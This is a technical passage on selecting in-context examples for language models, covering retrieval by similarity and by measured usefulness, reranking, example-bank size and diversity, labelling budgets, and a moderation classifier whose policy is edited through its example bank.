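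The same paper describes a way to use a retrieved solution without letting the model copy it. The model first writes down how the example and the query differ, then extracts the part of the method that should carry over. It then solves the query using only those notes. On AIME, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 34.0% without examples to 48.0%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gained 2.7 points. The method needs several model calls per query.

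### Measuring usefulness by trial

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Is Not Useful*, measured the usefulness of examples by trying them out on simulated robot tasks, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack. Each task had a bank of 20 recordings of the task to use as examples. The researchers compared ways of choosing a few recordings at a time, usually five, for the model controlling the robot. At each step, the model looks up the four frames in the chosen recordings that are most like the current camera image and uses them as context.

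To estimate how useful each recording was, they drew 60 random sets of five and ran the robot ten times with each set. They then fitted a score φᵢ for each recording i by minimising

Σ_S [y_S − ȳ − Σᵢ φᵢ(m_Sᵢ − m̄ᵢ)]² + λ Σᵢ φᵢ².

Here y_S is the success rate with set S, and m_Sᵢ is 1 if the set contains recording i and 0 otherwise. The bars mark averages over the 60 sets. The first part of the formula fits the scores to the differences in success rate between sets. The second part, with λ = 1, pulls the scores toward zero so that a few lucky runs don't produce an extreme score. This is ridge regression. The scores are relative, because adding one recording to a set of five means leaving out another.

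The data are noisy. If a set's true success rate is 70%, an estimate from ten runs has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 14 percentage points. Chance alone could account for 73–100% of the variation between sets. The regression reduces this noise by pooling runs, since each recording appears in about 15 of the 60 sets and so in about 150 runs. Even then, scores fitted on half of the robot's starting positions had an average correlation of only 0.14 with scores fitted on the other half, so the rank of any one recording is unreliable.

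As a group, though, the top five were clearly better. The researchers tested them from 40 new starting positions on each of 19 tasks:

| How the five recordings were chosen | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Highest usefulness scores | 66.4 |
| Most similar to the starting scene | 55.7 |
| Random | 55.5 |
| Lowest usefulness scores | 43.8 |

The top and bottom rows differ by more than they would if the scores were pure noise. Similarity, however, did no better than chance. On the seven tasks the researchers studied most closely, the correlation between a set's similarity to the test scenes and its success ranged from −0.14 to +0.33 and averaged +0.10.

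Similarity did help to select recordings of the right task when the scenes differed. When the researchers mixed in 20 recordings of another task with a different-looking scene, all five of the most similar recordings came from the right task. When two tasks shared a scene and differed only in the goal, about half did, as expected by chance. This choice matters because recordings of the wrong task cut success from 87.9% to 1.7% on the tasks used in the model's training. But in the main experiment every recording already showed the right task, so selecting by similarity could add little. KATE's bank was large and varied, which may be one reason why similarity helped it so much.

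The advantage also depended on the number of recordings chosen. On the seven tasks, choosing by usefulness beat choosing by similarity by 12.9 points with three recordings, 11.8 with five and 0.7 with ten. Ten is half of the bank, so any two methods will choose many of the same recordings. In two rounds of tests, using the five most useful recordings beat using the whole bank of 20 by 7.0 points.

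These results come from one version of one robot model. Li and colleagues tried three other versions, but these almost always failed whichever recordings they received, so no comparison was possible. For still images, *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations* (Lee, Lin and Diao, 2026) reports that the best selection method depends on the task. Its selector adds one example at a time and is trained with a reward when the model's numerical estimate improves. The selector beat nearest-neighbour retrieval on factual estimates, but nearest-neighbour retrieval remained best for subjective ratings.

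### Training a retriever on usefulness

Running trials with many sets is feasible for a bank of 20 recordings. It isn't feasible for every new query to a bank of 40,000 examples. Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, moved the trials to an earlier stage. Their method, EPR ("efficient prompt retriever"), uses a language model to label which examples help with which training cases, then trains an encoder to predict those labels. It works as follows:

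1. Take a training case with input x and known output y. Use BM25 to find 50 candidate examples whose outputs resemble y.
2. Put each candidate e in a prompt by itself, followed by x, and record the probability that the scoring model gives to the correct output, P(y | e, x).
3. Label the five candidates with the highest probabilities as positive and the five with the lowest as negative.
4. Train two encoders, one for queries and one for examples with their outputs, so that the dot product of their embeddings is high for positive pairs and low for negative ones.
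5. Encode the whole bank once, then retrieve by dot product as usual.

New queries require no scoring because the trained encoders replace that step. The negatives are informative because their outputs are also similar to the correct one, so the encoders must learn finer distinctions than those needed to reject obviously irrelevant examples.

For each training case, EPR minimises a contrastive loss:

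L = −ln [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ⁻)) ].

Here s⁺ is the dot product of the query's embedding with a positive example's embedding, and each sⱼ⁻ is the dot product of the query's embedding with a negative example's embedding. When s⁺ is well above every sⱼ⁻, the fraction is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. Each training batch contains B cases. Each case has one negative example of its own and also uses the positive and negative examples of the other B − 1 cases as negatives, for a total of 2B − 1.

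Suppose the shop's staff have sorted "My parcel still hasn't arrived" into Delivery, so it can serve as a training case. The scoring model gives "Delivery" a probability of 0.95 when the prompt contains "Where is my order?" and 0.60 when it contains "Please refund the parcel I sent back" instead. The order message becomes the positive example and the refund message the negative one. With B = 2, there are also two borrowed negatives.

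| | Order message (positive) | Refund message (negative) | Borrowed negatives | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot products before training | 1 | 2 | 0 and 0 | 1.49 |
| Dot products after training | 3 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.21 |

Before training, the encoder gives the refund message the highest dot product because of the shared word "parcel". The fraction is 2.72 / (2.72 + 7.39 + 1 + 1) = 0.22, so the loss is −ln 0.22, or about 1.5. The loss increases at a rate of 0.61 with the refund message's dot product, compared with 0.08 for each borrowed example, so most of the correction falls on the refund message. After training, the fraction is 20.09 / 24.80 = 0.81.

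Rubin and colleagues tested EPR on three tasks that turn ordinary language into a formal structure: splitting questions into steps (BREAK), turning commands into nested queries (MTOP), and turning requests into short programs (SMCalFlow). They used the same 2.7-billion-parameter model, GPT-Neo, to score examples and to produce answers.

| Percent correct | BREAK | MTOP | SMCalFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
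| Random examples | 1.7 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| Sentence-BERT embeddings | 21.6 | 48.7 | 43.6 |
| BM25 | 26.0 | 52.9 | 46.1 |
| Encoder trained on word overlap between outputs | 25.7 | 57.0 | 51.4 |
| EPR | 31.9 | 64.2 | 54.3 |
| Scoring candidates with the correct answer known | 43.1 | 71.6 | 73.7 |

Similarity was far better than random selection here, and training on usefulness added 3 to 7 points over the best alternative. One BREAK query was for the code of the airport with the fewest flights. The encoder trained on word overlap retrieved a question about the destination with the fewest flights, and the model answered incorrectly. EPR retrieved a question about the code of the city with the most students, which has a different subject but almost the same steps, and the model answered correctly.

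The method in the last row of the table can't be used in practice because it scores the candidates using the correct answer. Its results show that EPR's encoder captures only part of the information in the scoring model's scores, especially on SMCalFlow. The scoring is also imperfect. With a single example in the prompt, picking the candidate with the highest probability solved 33.3% of BREAK questions, but for 53.6% at least one of the 50 candidates led to a correct answer. EPR also scores each example alone, although the final prompt contains many. Two examples that each help may be redundant together, which is one reason varied sets can do better.

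### What trained retrievers learn

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Mechanics of Learning-Based Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, examined which kinds of similarity EPR captures. They compared its trained encoder with each of the 12 layers of ordinary BERT, where the lower layers mostly represent surface features such as wording and the upper ones represent meaning. The trained encoder resembled different layers on different tasks, which suggests that it learns how much weight to give wording and meaning. For translating English into computer commands, it relied more on wording, and BM25 also beat BERT embeddings.

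They also found that EPR partly predicts the answer. The examples it retrieves have outputs closer to the correct output than those chosen by BM25 or BERT, even though EPR receives only the query's input. This follows from the training labels, since examples with similar outputs tend to raise the probability of the correct output.

Rubin and colleagues' results show why this works so well on structured tasks. On MTOP, 84.5% of the model's outputs had the same structure as an example in the prompt, not counting names and other details taken from the query. Of these, 71.6% were correct, compared with 23.4% of the outputs with a new structure. Much of an example's usefulness here comes from having the right structure for the model to reuse, so examples help less when a query needs a structure the bank doesn't contain.

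If guessing the output is so important, an encoder could learn to do it from the bank's own labels, without a language model to score examples. Liu and colleagues trained an encoder this way and used its embeddings for retrieval. Averaged over five classification tasks with GPT-Neo, accuracy was 47.9% with plain BERT embeddings, 55.7% with EPR and 61.1% with their method. EPR was still better on tasks with longer outputs, such as SMCalFlow, where it scored 60.5% and their method scored 51.1%.

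For classification, the low-compute method raises the same doubt as KATE's sentiment encoder: the retriever may be doing most of the classification itself. The method also helped a stronger model less, with an average gain over BERT retrieval on four tasks of 12.7 points for GPT-Neo and 6.1 for OpenAI's text-davinci-002. A designer with enough labels to train such an encoder should therefore check whether the encoder's own predictions are already good enough.

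### Retrieving by similarity, then reranking by usefulness

Song and colleagues use a second model to rerank the 20 candidates that similarity retrieval returns. They show it the query and one candidate at a time, including the candidate's label, and ask whether the candidate would be a useful example for classifying the query. The probability of a yes is the candidate's score, and the k highest-scoring candidates go into the prompt.

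This judge is a decision model, a language model specialised in giving probabilities for a choice between options. Song and colleagues used two open ones, JEV with 9 billion weights and NeoJev with 4 billion. These are the average accuracies at k = 8 over five classification datasets covering question types, sentiment, news topics and whether one sentence follows from another:

| Answering model | Similarity only | Reranked by JEV | Reranked by NeoJev |
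|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64.11 | 67.45 | 67.41 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 73.84 | 78.29 | 80.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.99 | 80.76 | 81.45 |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.73 | 82.96 | 83.27 |

The two small models gained 3.3 to 6.3 points and the two larger ones 1.2 to 3.5. The smaller judge usually made better choices than the larger one. With only one example in the prompt, reranking lowered the average for Llama 3.2 1B.

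The averages also hide a failure on the film reviews of SST-2, where reranking by NeoJev lowered Llama 3.2 1B's score from 65.48% to 61.12%. The same model scored 89.68% with no examples. Comparing against that baseline would have shown that better selection was the wrong remedy in this case.

Some of the gain may come from the judge solving the task. The judge is given both the query and the candidate's label, so if it can classify the query, it will probably favour examples with the correct label. A small answering model can then copy the most common label among its examples. This would explain why the gains shrink as the answering model gets stronger. Asking the judge to classify the query directly would be a useful comparison, and might also need less compute.

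Reranking this way takes 20 runs of the judge for every query. To avoid them, Song and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict JEV's scores from the embeddings of the query, the candidate and its label. The network needs so little compute that it can compare combinations of examples as well as single ones. At k = 4 it raised accuracy over plain retrieval by 2.99 points on Llama 3.2 1B and 3.68 points on Qwen3 1.7B. On two much stronger models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, it added only 0.96 and 0.60 points.

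Another option is to judge whole sets of examples. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Easier to Judge than to Find*, draw random sets with one example per label and record which sets lead the model to the right answer on training queries. They then train small classifiers on these records to predict whether a given set will work for a given query. For a new query, the system draws random sets until a classifier accepts one or it reaches a limit. If it reaches the limit, it uses a random set and flags the query as risky.

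On the same five datasets, this method averaged 77.6% with Llama 3 8B, against 74.8% for BM25 and 73.3% for random examples. Three earlier trained selectors scored 73.6%, 72.1% and 71.5%, so none of them beat BM25 and two did worse than random selection. But when Song and colleagues ran the new method with only 20 candidates, it beat plain embedding retrieval by 1.2 points on Qwen3 1.7B and fell slightly behind on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 8B.

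### Labelling costs and transfer

Labeling examples by usefulness takes a lot of computation because each label requires running a language model. EPR scores 50 candidates for every training case, which comes to 800,000 runs for MTOP's 16,000 cases and 2.2 million for BREAK's 44,000. The runs are short, since the model only has to score a known output. The robot labels took 600 full attempts at each task, or about 8.4 hours on a graphics processor.

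Simpler searches can provide much of the benefit. Li and colleagues also ran ten random sets of recordings ten times each and kept the best set. This took 100 runs instead of 600 and captured about two-thirds of the gain over selecting by similarity. In *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, Purohit, V and colleagues (2025) spend model calls only on sets that could still score best. They report 87% fewer calls than earlier methods with no loss of accuracy. Skill-KNN and GraphIC need no usefulness labels, but they need extra model calls for each query.

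A small model's labels can be used to choose examples for a larger model, at least for structured tasks like MTOP and BREAK. Rubin and colleagues used GPT-Neo's labels to choose examples for GPT-3, which is about 65 times larger, and raised its MTOP score from 52.5% with BM25 to 62.6%. Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained on code, did no better on BREAK with its own labels (29.3%) than with GPT-Neo's (29.5%).

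Transfer between tasks is less reliable. Liu and colleagues found that an EPR retriever trained on one task and used on another generally did worse than their label-free mixture of BERT layers. Training on many tasks at once seems to help. *Retrieve In-Context Examples for LLMs* describes a retriever that also improved results on tasks it was not trained on. On a dataset left out of its training, Song and colleagues' small network kept about half of its gain, adding 1.56 points on Llama 3.2 1B and 1.98 on Qwen3 1.7B.

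The possible gain also depends on how many queries are sensitive to the choice of examples. Wang and colleagues measured this by testing each query with 1,000 random sets of examples. On SST-2, Llama 3 8B answered 94.0% of queries correctly with almost any set and 5.3% incorrectly with almost any set, leaving less than 1% for which the choice mattered much. On TREC, which asks for the type of a question, that share was 28%. The proportions also vary by model. On MNLI, Llama 3 8B got 25.8% of queries wrong with nearly every random set, compared with 9.9% for Qwen2.5 7B.

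A small version of this test can show whether usefulness labels are worth collecting. A developer can run a few hundred labelled queries, each with about ten random example sets, and count how many queries are answered correctly with some sets and incorrectly with others. If there are few, even a perfect selector of such sets would improve accuracy little. The test has to use the model that will answer the real queries, and it can miss queries that need one rare example from the bank.

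## How large the bank should be and what to put in it

Retrieval can find the right kind of example for a query only if the bank contains one. Adding examples makes a close match more likely, but the benefit shrinks as the bank grows, and poorly chosen additions can make the answers worse.

### How distance shrinks as the bank grows

Suppose the query and the n examples in the bank are independent draws from the same source. The intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of independent directions in which their embeddings vary. For customers' messages, d is far smaller than the number of values an encoder outputs for each text, which may be 768.

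Draw a small ball of radius r around the query. Its volume is proportional to r^d, so if the density of examples is roughly constant nearby, each example has a chance of c r^d of falling inside. The constant c is larger for common kinds of query and smaller for rare ones. The chance that all n examples miss the ball is

(1 − c r^d)^n ≈ exp(−n c r^d).

Setting this to one half gives the median distance to the nearest example:

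r = (ln 2 / (c n))^(1/d).

For a given query, only the bank size n can change, so the distance shrinks as n^(−1/d). With d = 10, a bank ten times as large cuts the distance by about 21%, because 10^(−0.1) = 0.79. Halving the distance requires 2^10 = 1,024 times as many examples.

| Intrinsic dimension | Cut in distance with ten times the examples | Growth needed to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|
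| 2 | 68% | 4 times |
| 5 | 37% | 32 times |
| 10 | 21% | 1,024 times |
| 20 | 11% | about 1 million times |

For embeddings of length one, the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos, so the gap between the cosine and 1 shrinks as n^(−2/d). If d = 10 and the nearest of 1,000 examples has a similarity of 0.60, the nearest of 10,000 should have about 0.75 and the nearest of 100,000 about 0.84. Showing more examples lowers their average similarity, because the tenth-nearest example is about as far away as the nearest would be in a bank a tenth of the size.

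Real banks often depart from these assumptions. If the shop starts selling furniture, thousands of old messages about books won't bring the bank closer to the new queries. Duplicate examples increase n without bringing the bank closer to any query. Some queries repeat a stored example almost word for word, as about a third of the Natural Questions test set did, and for these the distance is already close to zero. The formula also describes only close neighbours. In a small bank of varied texts, even the nearest example may be so far away that the density there is quite different from the density around the query.

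*Robust Active Learning for Few-Shot Example Selection in Text-to-SQL* (Pourhabib, 2026) assumes that accuracy falls by at most a fixed amount for each unit of distance between the query and a nearby example. Under this assumption, the most accuracy a query can lose through distance also shrinks as n^(−1/d). This assumption fails on the geometry problems where similar examples did worse than dissimilar ones. For such tasks, a larger bank may provide closer examples without improving accuracy.

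### When more examples made translations worse

Zebaze and colleagues tested eight banks for translating English into Swahili with BLOOM 7B1, a multilingual model. Four banks contained only professional translations from FLORES-200, the collection that also supplied the test sentences. The other four combined all 997 of these translations with sentence pairs from NLLB, a larger collection of lower quality.

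| Professional pairs | Lower-quality pairs | Mean similarity of the ten retrieved examples | Vendi score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.04 | 9.4 | 131.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.12 | 81.2 | 90.9 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.18 | 274.8 | 79.9 |
| 997 | 0 | 0.20 | 388.2 | 77.4 |
| 997 | 1,000 | 0.21 | 384.4 | 222.7 |
| 997 | 5,000 | 0.22 | 349.9 | 301.8 |
| 997 | 10,000 | 0.23 | 347.5 | 306.3 |
| 997 | 20,000 | 0.24 | 349.5 | 356.5 |

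Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, and the researchers took high perplexity as a sign of low quality. The similarities come from the SONAR encoder and show the expected diminishing returns. The mean similarity was 0.04 with a bank of ten. The first 997 examples raised it to 0.20, and the next 20,000 added only 0.04.

The rise from 100 to 997 examples fits the distance formula with d at about 50. At that rate, a bank of 20,997 should have reached a similarity of about 0.30, so the NLLB pairs probably brought fewer close matches than the same number of sentences from the original source would have. The value of 50 is only rough, because the formula is for close neighbours and a cosine of 0.20 means the embeddings are nearly at right angles.

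The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced, estimates how many distinct examples a bank effectively contains. Take the n × n table of cosine similarities between the examples, divide every entry by n and find the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of the result. These add up to 1, like proportions, and the score is

exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

A bank of identical examples scores 1, and a bank of n examples with no similarity to one another scores n. The two messages "My parcel still hasn't arrived" and "Where is my order?" have a similarity of 0.96. Their normalized similarity matrix has eigenvalues of 0.98 and 0.02, so together they score 1.10, little more than a single example would.

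Unlike a simple count, the score can fall when a bank grows. Two unrelated messages score 2, but nine copies of one and a single copy of the other score 1.38. This explains how diversity could drop from 388 to about 350 when a less varied collection came to dominate the bank. The bank still contained every original example, so it covered no less than before.

Translations improved as the bank grew from 10 to 997 professional pairs, then got worse as the researchers added NLLB pairs, even though the retrieved examples were slightly more similar to the queries. Quality fell most with random selection and least with SONAR, probably because SONAR retrieved more of the professional translations than BM25 did. KATE, whose examples all came from one training set, had kept improving as its bank grew to 70,000.

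The experiment can't show whether the FLORES examples helped because professionals had translated them, because they matched the test sentences in style and subject, or both. It also doesn't show what adding 20,000 more professional translations would have done. But it shows that a higher average similarity is poor evidence that a larger bank is better.

### Choosing which cases to label

A developer often has plenty of unlabelled cases and a budget for labelling only n of them. Berger, Baumel and Stanovsky (2024), in *In-Context Learning on a Budget*, compared four ways to spend it:

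- Random choice.
- Central choice, which takes the n cases closest to the average embedding. These are typical cases, but they may all resemble one another.
- Clustering, which sorts the cases into n groups and takes the one nearest the centre of each group.
- Vote-k, which looks for cases that resemble many others without resembling the cases already in the bank.

Vote-k comes from Su, Kasai and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners*. The k in its name is a number of neighbours, which they set to 150, and has nothing to do with the number of examples in the prompt. The method works as follows:

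1. Encode every unlabelled case and link it to the 150 other cases with the highest cosine similarity.
2. Score each case by adding up votes from the unchosen cases that have it among their 150 neighbours. A vote is worth 10^(−m), where m is the number of chosen cases among the voter's own neighbours.
3. Choose the case with the highest score, recalculate the scores and repeat until the chosen cases use up a tenth of the budget.
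4. Label these cases and put them in a prompt as examples. Have the language model answer every remaining case, and record the average log probability of each answer as a measure of confidence.
5. Sort the remaining cases by confidence into n equal groups and drop the most confident tenth of the groups. From each of the others, take the case with the highest score and label it.

At first every vote is worth 1, so a message that 40 others list as a neighbour scores 40. If 30 of those voters then have one neighbour chosen, their votes drop to 0.1 each and the message's score falls to 10 + 30 × 0.1 = 13. A message from a less crowded area may then score higher.

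Su and colleagues tested vote-k on ten datasets, mostly with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. With 100 labels, vote-k beat random choice by an average of 5.2 points. On six of the ten datasets, 18 cases chosen by vote-k did better than 100 random ones. Most of the benefit came from the votes. On three tasks, taking the highest-scoring cases without the confidence step lost only 1.1 to 1.2 points and ran more than ten times faster.

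Vote-k's advantage also depended on similarity retrieval. When Su and colleagues instead drew examples at random from the 100 labelled cases, the advantage disappeared, and on a dialogue task the vote-k bank scored 35.6%, against 43.8% for a randomly chosen bank. A varied bank includes unusual cases, which do little harm as long as only similar queries retrieve them.

Vote-k has done less well in later tests. Berger and colleagues used GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro to mark names in sentences, identify parts of speech and work out which word depends on which. They retrieved five examples for each query. No selection method was consistently best, and random choice did about as well as the others. On marking names, GPT-4 reached 78% of the best fine-tuned system's score with either random choice or vote-k, 75% with clustering and 67% with central choice.

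All four methods needed few labels. With 220 labelled sentences for the name-marking task and 138 for the two grammar tasks, every model reached more than 88% of the score it got when the bank was the full training set. That percentage includes whatever the models could do from the instructions alone, so it overstates how much of the examples' benefit the small banks preserved.

Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Verb-ICL*, ran a broader comparison on six tasks that involve extracting information from text or turning requests into formal queries. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's average scores, with the same retriever throughout:

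| How the cases were chosen | 16 labels | 64 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.7 | 50.7 |
| Vote-k | 39.8 | 50.6 |
| Clustering | 42.1 | 51.7 |
| Word-level coverage | 45.0 | 53.6 |
| Word-level coverage, with notes on errors | 46.6 | 56.0 |

Word-level coverage gives each word its own embedding, which depends on the words around it. For every word in the unlabelled collection, the method finds the most similar word in any chosen case, then adds up these similarities. It repeatedly adds the case that raises this total most. This suits tasks where the answer depends on parts of a sentence, since one embedding for the whole sentence can miss local patterns. Choosing the longest cases did worse than choosing at random on two of the tasks, so the method doesn't work just by collecting more words.

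The last row adds notes to the examples. The model tries each labelled case using the others as examples. When it makes a mistake, GPT-4.1 sees the correct answer and writes a short note on how to handle similar cases, and the bank stores this note with the example. With 64 labels on a set of flight requests, these notes raised the score from 48.7 to 52.9, while notes written without access to the correct answer lowered it to 47.9.

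The difference between the early and later results may come partly from the models. In Su and colleagues' tests on a common-sense task, vote-k's advantage over random selection was 7.5 points with a 2.7-billion-parameter model and 2.6 points with GPT-3. The advantage also depends on the source of the queries, growing from 5.5 to 9.9 points when a toxicity classifier was given comments about different demographic groups from those in its bank.

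The distance formula suggests another reason why random choice is hard to beat. Suppose the queries fall into groups with a similar spread, and group i makes up a share pᵢ of the queries and gets nᵢ of the labels. The average distance to the nearest example is then proportional to

Σᵢ pᵢ nᵢ^(−1/d).

For a fixed number of labels, this is smallest when nᵢ is proportional to pᵢ^(d/(d+1)). With d = 10 the exponent is 10/11, so each group's share of the labels should be close to its share of the queries, which is roughly what choosing examples at random gives. If one group makes up 99% of the queries and another 1%, the small group should get about 1.5% of the labels.

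### Rare cases and duplicates

Average results can be good even when results on rare queries are poor. If a type of query makes up 1% of the total, a random bank of 200 has a 13% chance of containing no example of it. For a type that makes up 0.5%, the chance is 37%. Even when the bank contains examples of a rare type, they tend to be farther from the query. With d = 10, if examples are 100 times sparser around a query, its nearest example is about 1.6 times as far away.

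Pourhabib's study of database queries deals with this by dividing the cases into subject areas. If every area has at least one example, the average accuracy is at least

Ā − L Σⱼ πⱼ hⱼ,

minus a term for unreliable examples. Ā is the best average accuracy the model could reach, L is the loss per unit of distance, πⱼ is area j's share of the queries, and hⱼ is the distance from that area's most isolated query to its nearest example in the same area. An area with no example gets no such guarantee.

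One of the study's two collections came from a company's supply-chain system, in which a single area held 350 of the 477 cases. A rule that chose the most informative cases regardless of area took most of its cases from that one. Limiting each batch of labels to one case per area gave better database queries than choosing at random from the whole collection. Within each area, random choice did as well as the full statistical method, so the gain came from the division into areas.

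For the shop, this would mean labelling a few messages from each department in every batch, including the small Account department, before adding more about late parcels. Sampling by department is only a starting point, because a large department such as Billing may contain rare problems too.

Duplicates waste labeling effort and space in the prompt. If the shop's bank held three copies of "Where is my order?", top-k retrieval with k = 3 would return all three and leave out the message about the courier. Pourhabib argues that repetition can also make the model rely too heavily on one pattern. Exact copies are easy to remove, but near-copies need more care. Two messages that differ by one word may belong to different departments, and keeping both can show the model where the boundary between them is. If exact copies have different labels, a person needs to check the labels before either copy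 goes back into the bank.

It isn't clear that shrinking a bank helps, except by removing copies. Li and colleagues found that removing only the worst of their 20 robot recordings made no detectable difference. Keeping all 20 and ranking them by usefulness raised the success rate by 4.5 points, but the gain narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). *VICTR* (2026) reports that, in other robot experiments, performance generally improved as the bank grew from one recording to ten.

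A small, varied subset can also help search a large bank without replacing it. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Efficient and Effective In-context Demonstration Selection with Coreset*, started with a bank of 12,000 examples that combined images and text. They clustered these and chose a core of about 300, taking more from clusters that were spread out and far from the rest. They tested the model on each core example, using every example in the bank in turn as the only one in the prompt, and recorded how well it did. For a new query, a bank example's score is the average of its results, with more weight on core examples similar to the query.

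This raised accuracy over plain similarity retrieval by 5.18 points on questions about images and 5.78 points on identifying dog breeds. Retrieval took about the same time, but trying 12,000 examples on 300 core cases beforehand takes 3.6 million runs of the model.

### Changing a moderation policy by editing the bank

Some systems use a bank of past decisions to apply rules that change often. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, built at Meta to detect unsafe prompts, such as requests for violent or sexual images. For each new prompt, the system retrieves the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones, with short explanations of their labels. A version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned for this task then classifies the new prompt as safe or unsafe.

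The researchers built the main bank from about 61,000 labelled prompts. For each concept in the data, they formed seven clusters of safe prompts and seven of unsafe ones, then kept the prompt at the centre of each cluster, which gave 7,050 examples. They then tested the system on two datasets from other sources, adding as many as 1,691 examples to the bank from separate portions of those datasets. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when the system ranks every unsafe prompt above every safe one. They averaged it over the original prompts and eight altered versions, such as ones with typos or extra spaces.

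| Examples added to the main bank | Score on the I2P++ dataset |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.235 |
| 212 | 0.501 |
| 425 | 0.554 |
| 850 | 0.577 |
| 1,691 | 0.677 |

The first 212 examples supplied 60% of the total gain, which fits the idea that the first examples from a new source help most. But the later gains were uneven, and the last doubling helped more than the previous two combined. On the second dataset, the full set raised the score from 0.914 without additions to 0.974.

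Part of the improvement on I2P++ may come from recognising which dataset a prompt came from. I2P++ takes all its unsafe prompts from one dataset, and its safe prompts are ordinary photo captions from another. Once the bank contains both kinds, the classifier can do well by telling captions from other prompts, without judging harm any better.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether changing the bank's labels changes the classifier's answers. They swapped every "safe" and "unsafe" label in the main bank and removed the explanations. The classifier then changed its answer from safe to unsafe for 99.49% of the truly safe prompts, but from unsafe to safe for only 12.29% of the truly unsafe ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training.

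A moderator can therefore probably tighten a rule by adding or relabelling examples, but may not be able to relax one this way. Swapping every label is an extreme test, and the model might follow a narrower change, such as allowing medical images that a previous rule banned. Edits to the bank take effect within minutes to hours, whereas retraining typically takes days to weeks. A team that relaxes a rule should still test prompts that the old rule banned and the new one allows, because the model may keep rejecting them.

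### Can one embedding per example find everything?

A bank may contain the right examples without the encoder being able to retrieve them together. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit that depends on D, the number of entries in each embedding. Suppose that for every possible set of k examples, some query ranks exactly those k first. Suppose also that the lowest score in the set always exceeds the highest score outside it by at least 2γ. Then

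D ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples from n.

The proof compares volumes. Two queries that retrieve different sets must be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around the C(n, k) queries don't overlap. The queries have length one, so all these balls fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. This gives C(n, k) × γ^D ≤ (1 + γ)^D, and rearranging it gives the limit. With γ = 0.1, the smallest values of D that it allows are:

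| Bank size | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 23 | 135 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 33 | 233 |
| 1,000,000 | 12 | 52 | 425 |

An encoder that produces 768 entries per embedding exceeds all these values by a wide margin, so the limit alone doesn't restrict an ordinary example bank. But real requirements are higher than the theoretical minimum. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the embeddings directly, without using text, they needed more than 18 entries to retrieve every pair from 100 items, compared with a minimum of 4. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that 768 entries would be enough for every pair from about 1.7 million items.

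Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*. They proved that a number of entries proportional to k ln n is enough for nearly the largest possible gap between the right and wrong examples. For a given k, multiplying the bank size by ten therefore increases this number by a fixed amount. They also found that a different training objective from the one Weller and colleagues used separated the right and wrong items with far fewer entries, so the estimate of 1.7 million partly reflects the training method.

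Actual encoders can fail long before they reach such limits. Weller and colleagues created LIMIT, a collection of 50,000 short descriptions of what people like, with 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?" that each have two correct descriptions. The leading embedding models found less than 20% of the correct descriptions in their top 100 results. They also failed on a version with only 46 descriptions, although directly adjusted embeddings with just 12 dimensions could solve it.

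The encoders' training therefore seems to be a bigger problem than the size of their embeddings. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy* (2026) supports this, reporting that encoders often perform far below what the positions of the stored texts would allow, on both LIMIT and realistic tests. Larger banks can make the errors worse. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that wrong matches accumulate as a collection grows, and that embedding search deteriorates faster than methods that match words.

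Choosing in-context examples is usually easier than the retrieval task in LIMIT, because many different sets can work equally well, as Zebaze and colleagues found when they compared encoders. It is harder when a query combines several requirements and only a few examples show any of them. For instance, a database question might need both a rare operation and a particular date format.

Other search methods can help in such cases. BM25 was almost perfect on LIMIT, but on the small version its score fell by nearly 90% when the researchers replaced the items with synonyms, while a Qwen3 encoder's score fell by 39%. Methods that store several embeddings per text also did much better on LIMIT than single embeddings. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) proved that for some collections a single embedding would have to be exponentially larger to rank the texts equally well. A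 language model can also rerank the texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given all 46 descriptions at once.

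## Balancing similarity and diversity in the chosen set

Top-k retrieval scores each example separately, so nothing stops it from filling the prompt with near-copies. Examples that lie close to the query also tend to lie close to one another. If two embeddings of length one each have a positive similarity c to the query, their similarity to each other is at least

2c² − 1.

For c = 0.95 this minimum is 0.81, but for c = 0.60 it is −0.28, which rules out very little. In the earlier calculation with ten intrinsic dimensions, enlarging the bank from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raised the nearest example's similarity to the query from 0.60 to 0.84. Two examples at 0.84 must have a similarity of at least 0.41 to each other, so a larger bank can make the chosen set more repetitive.

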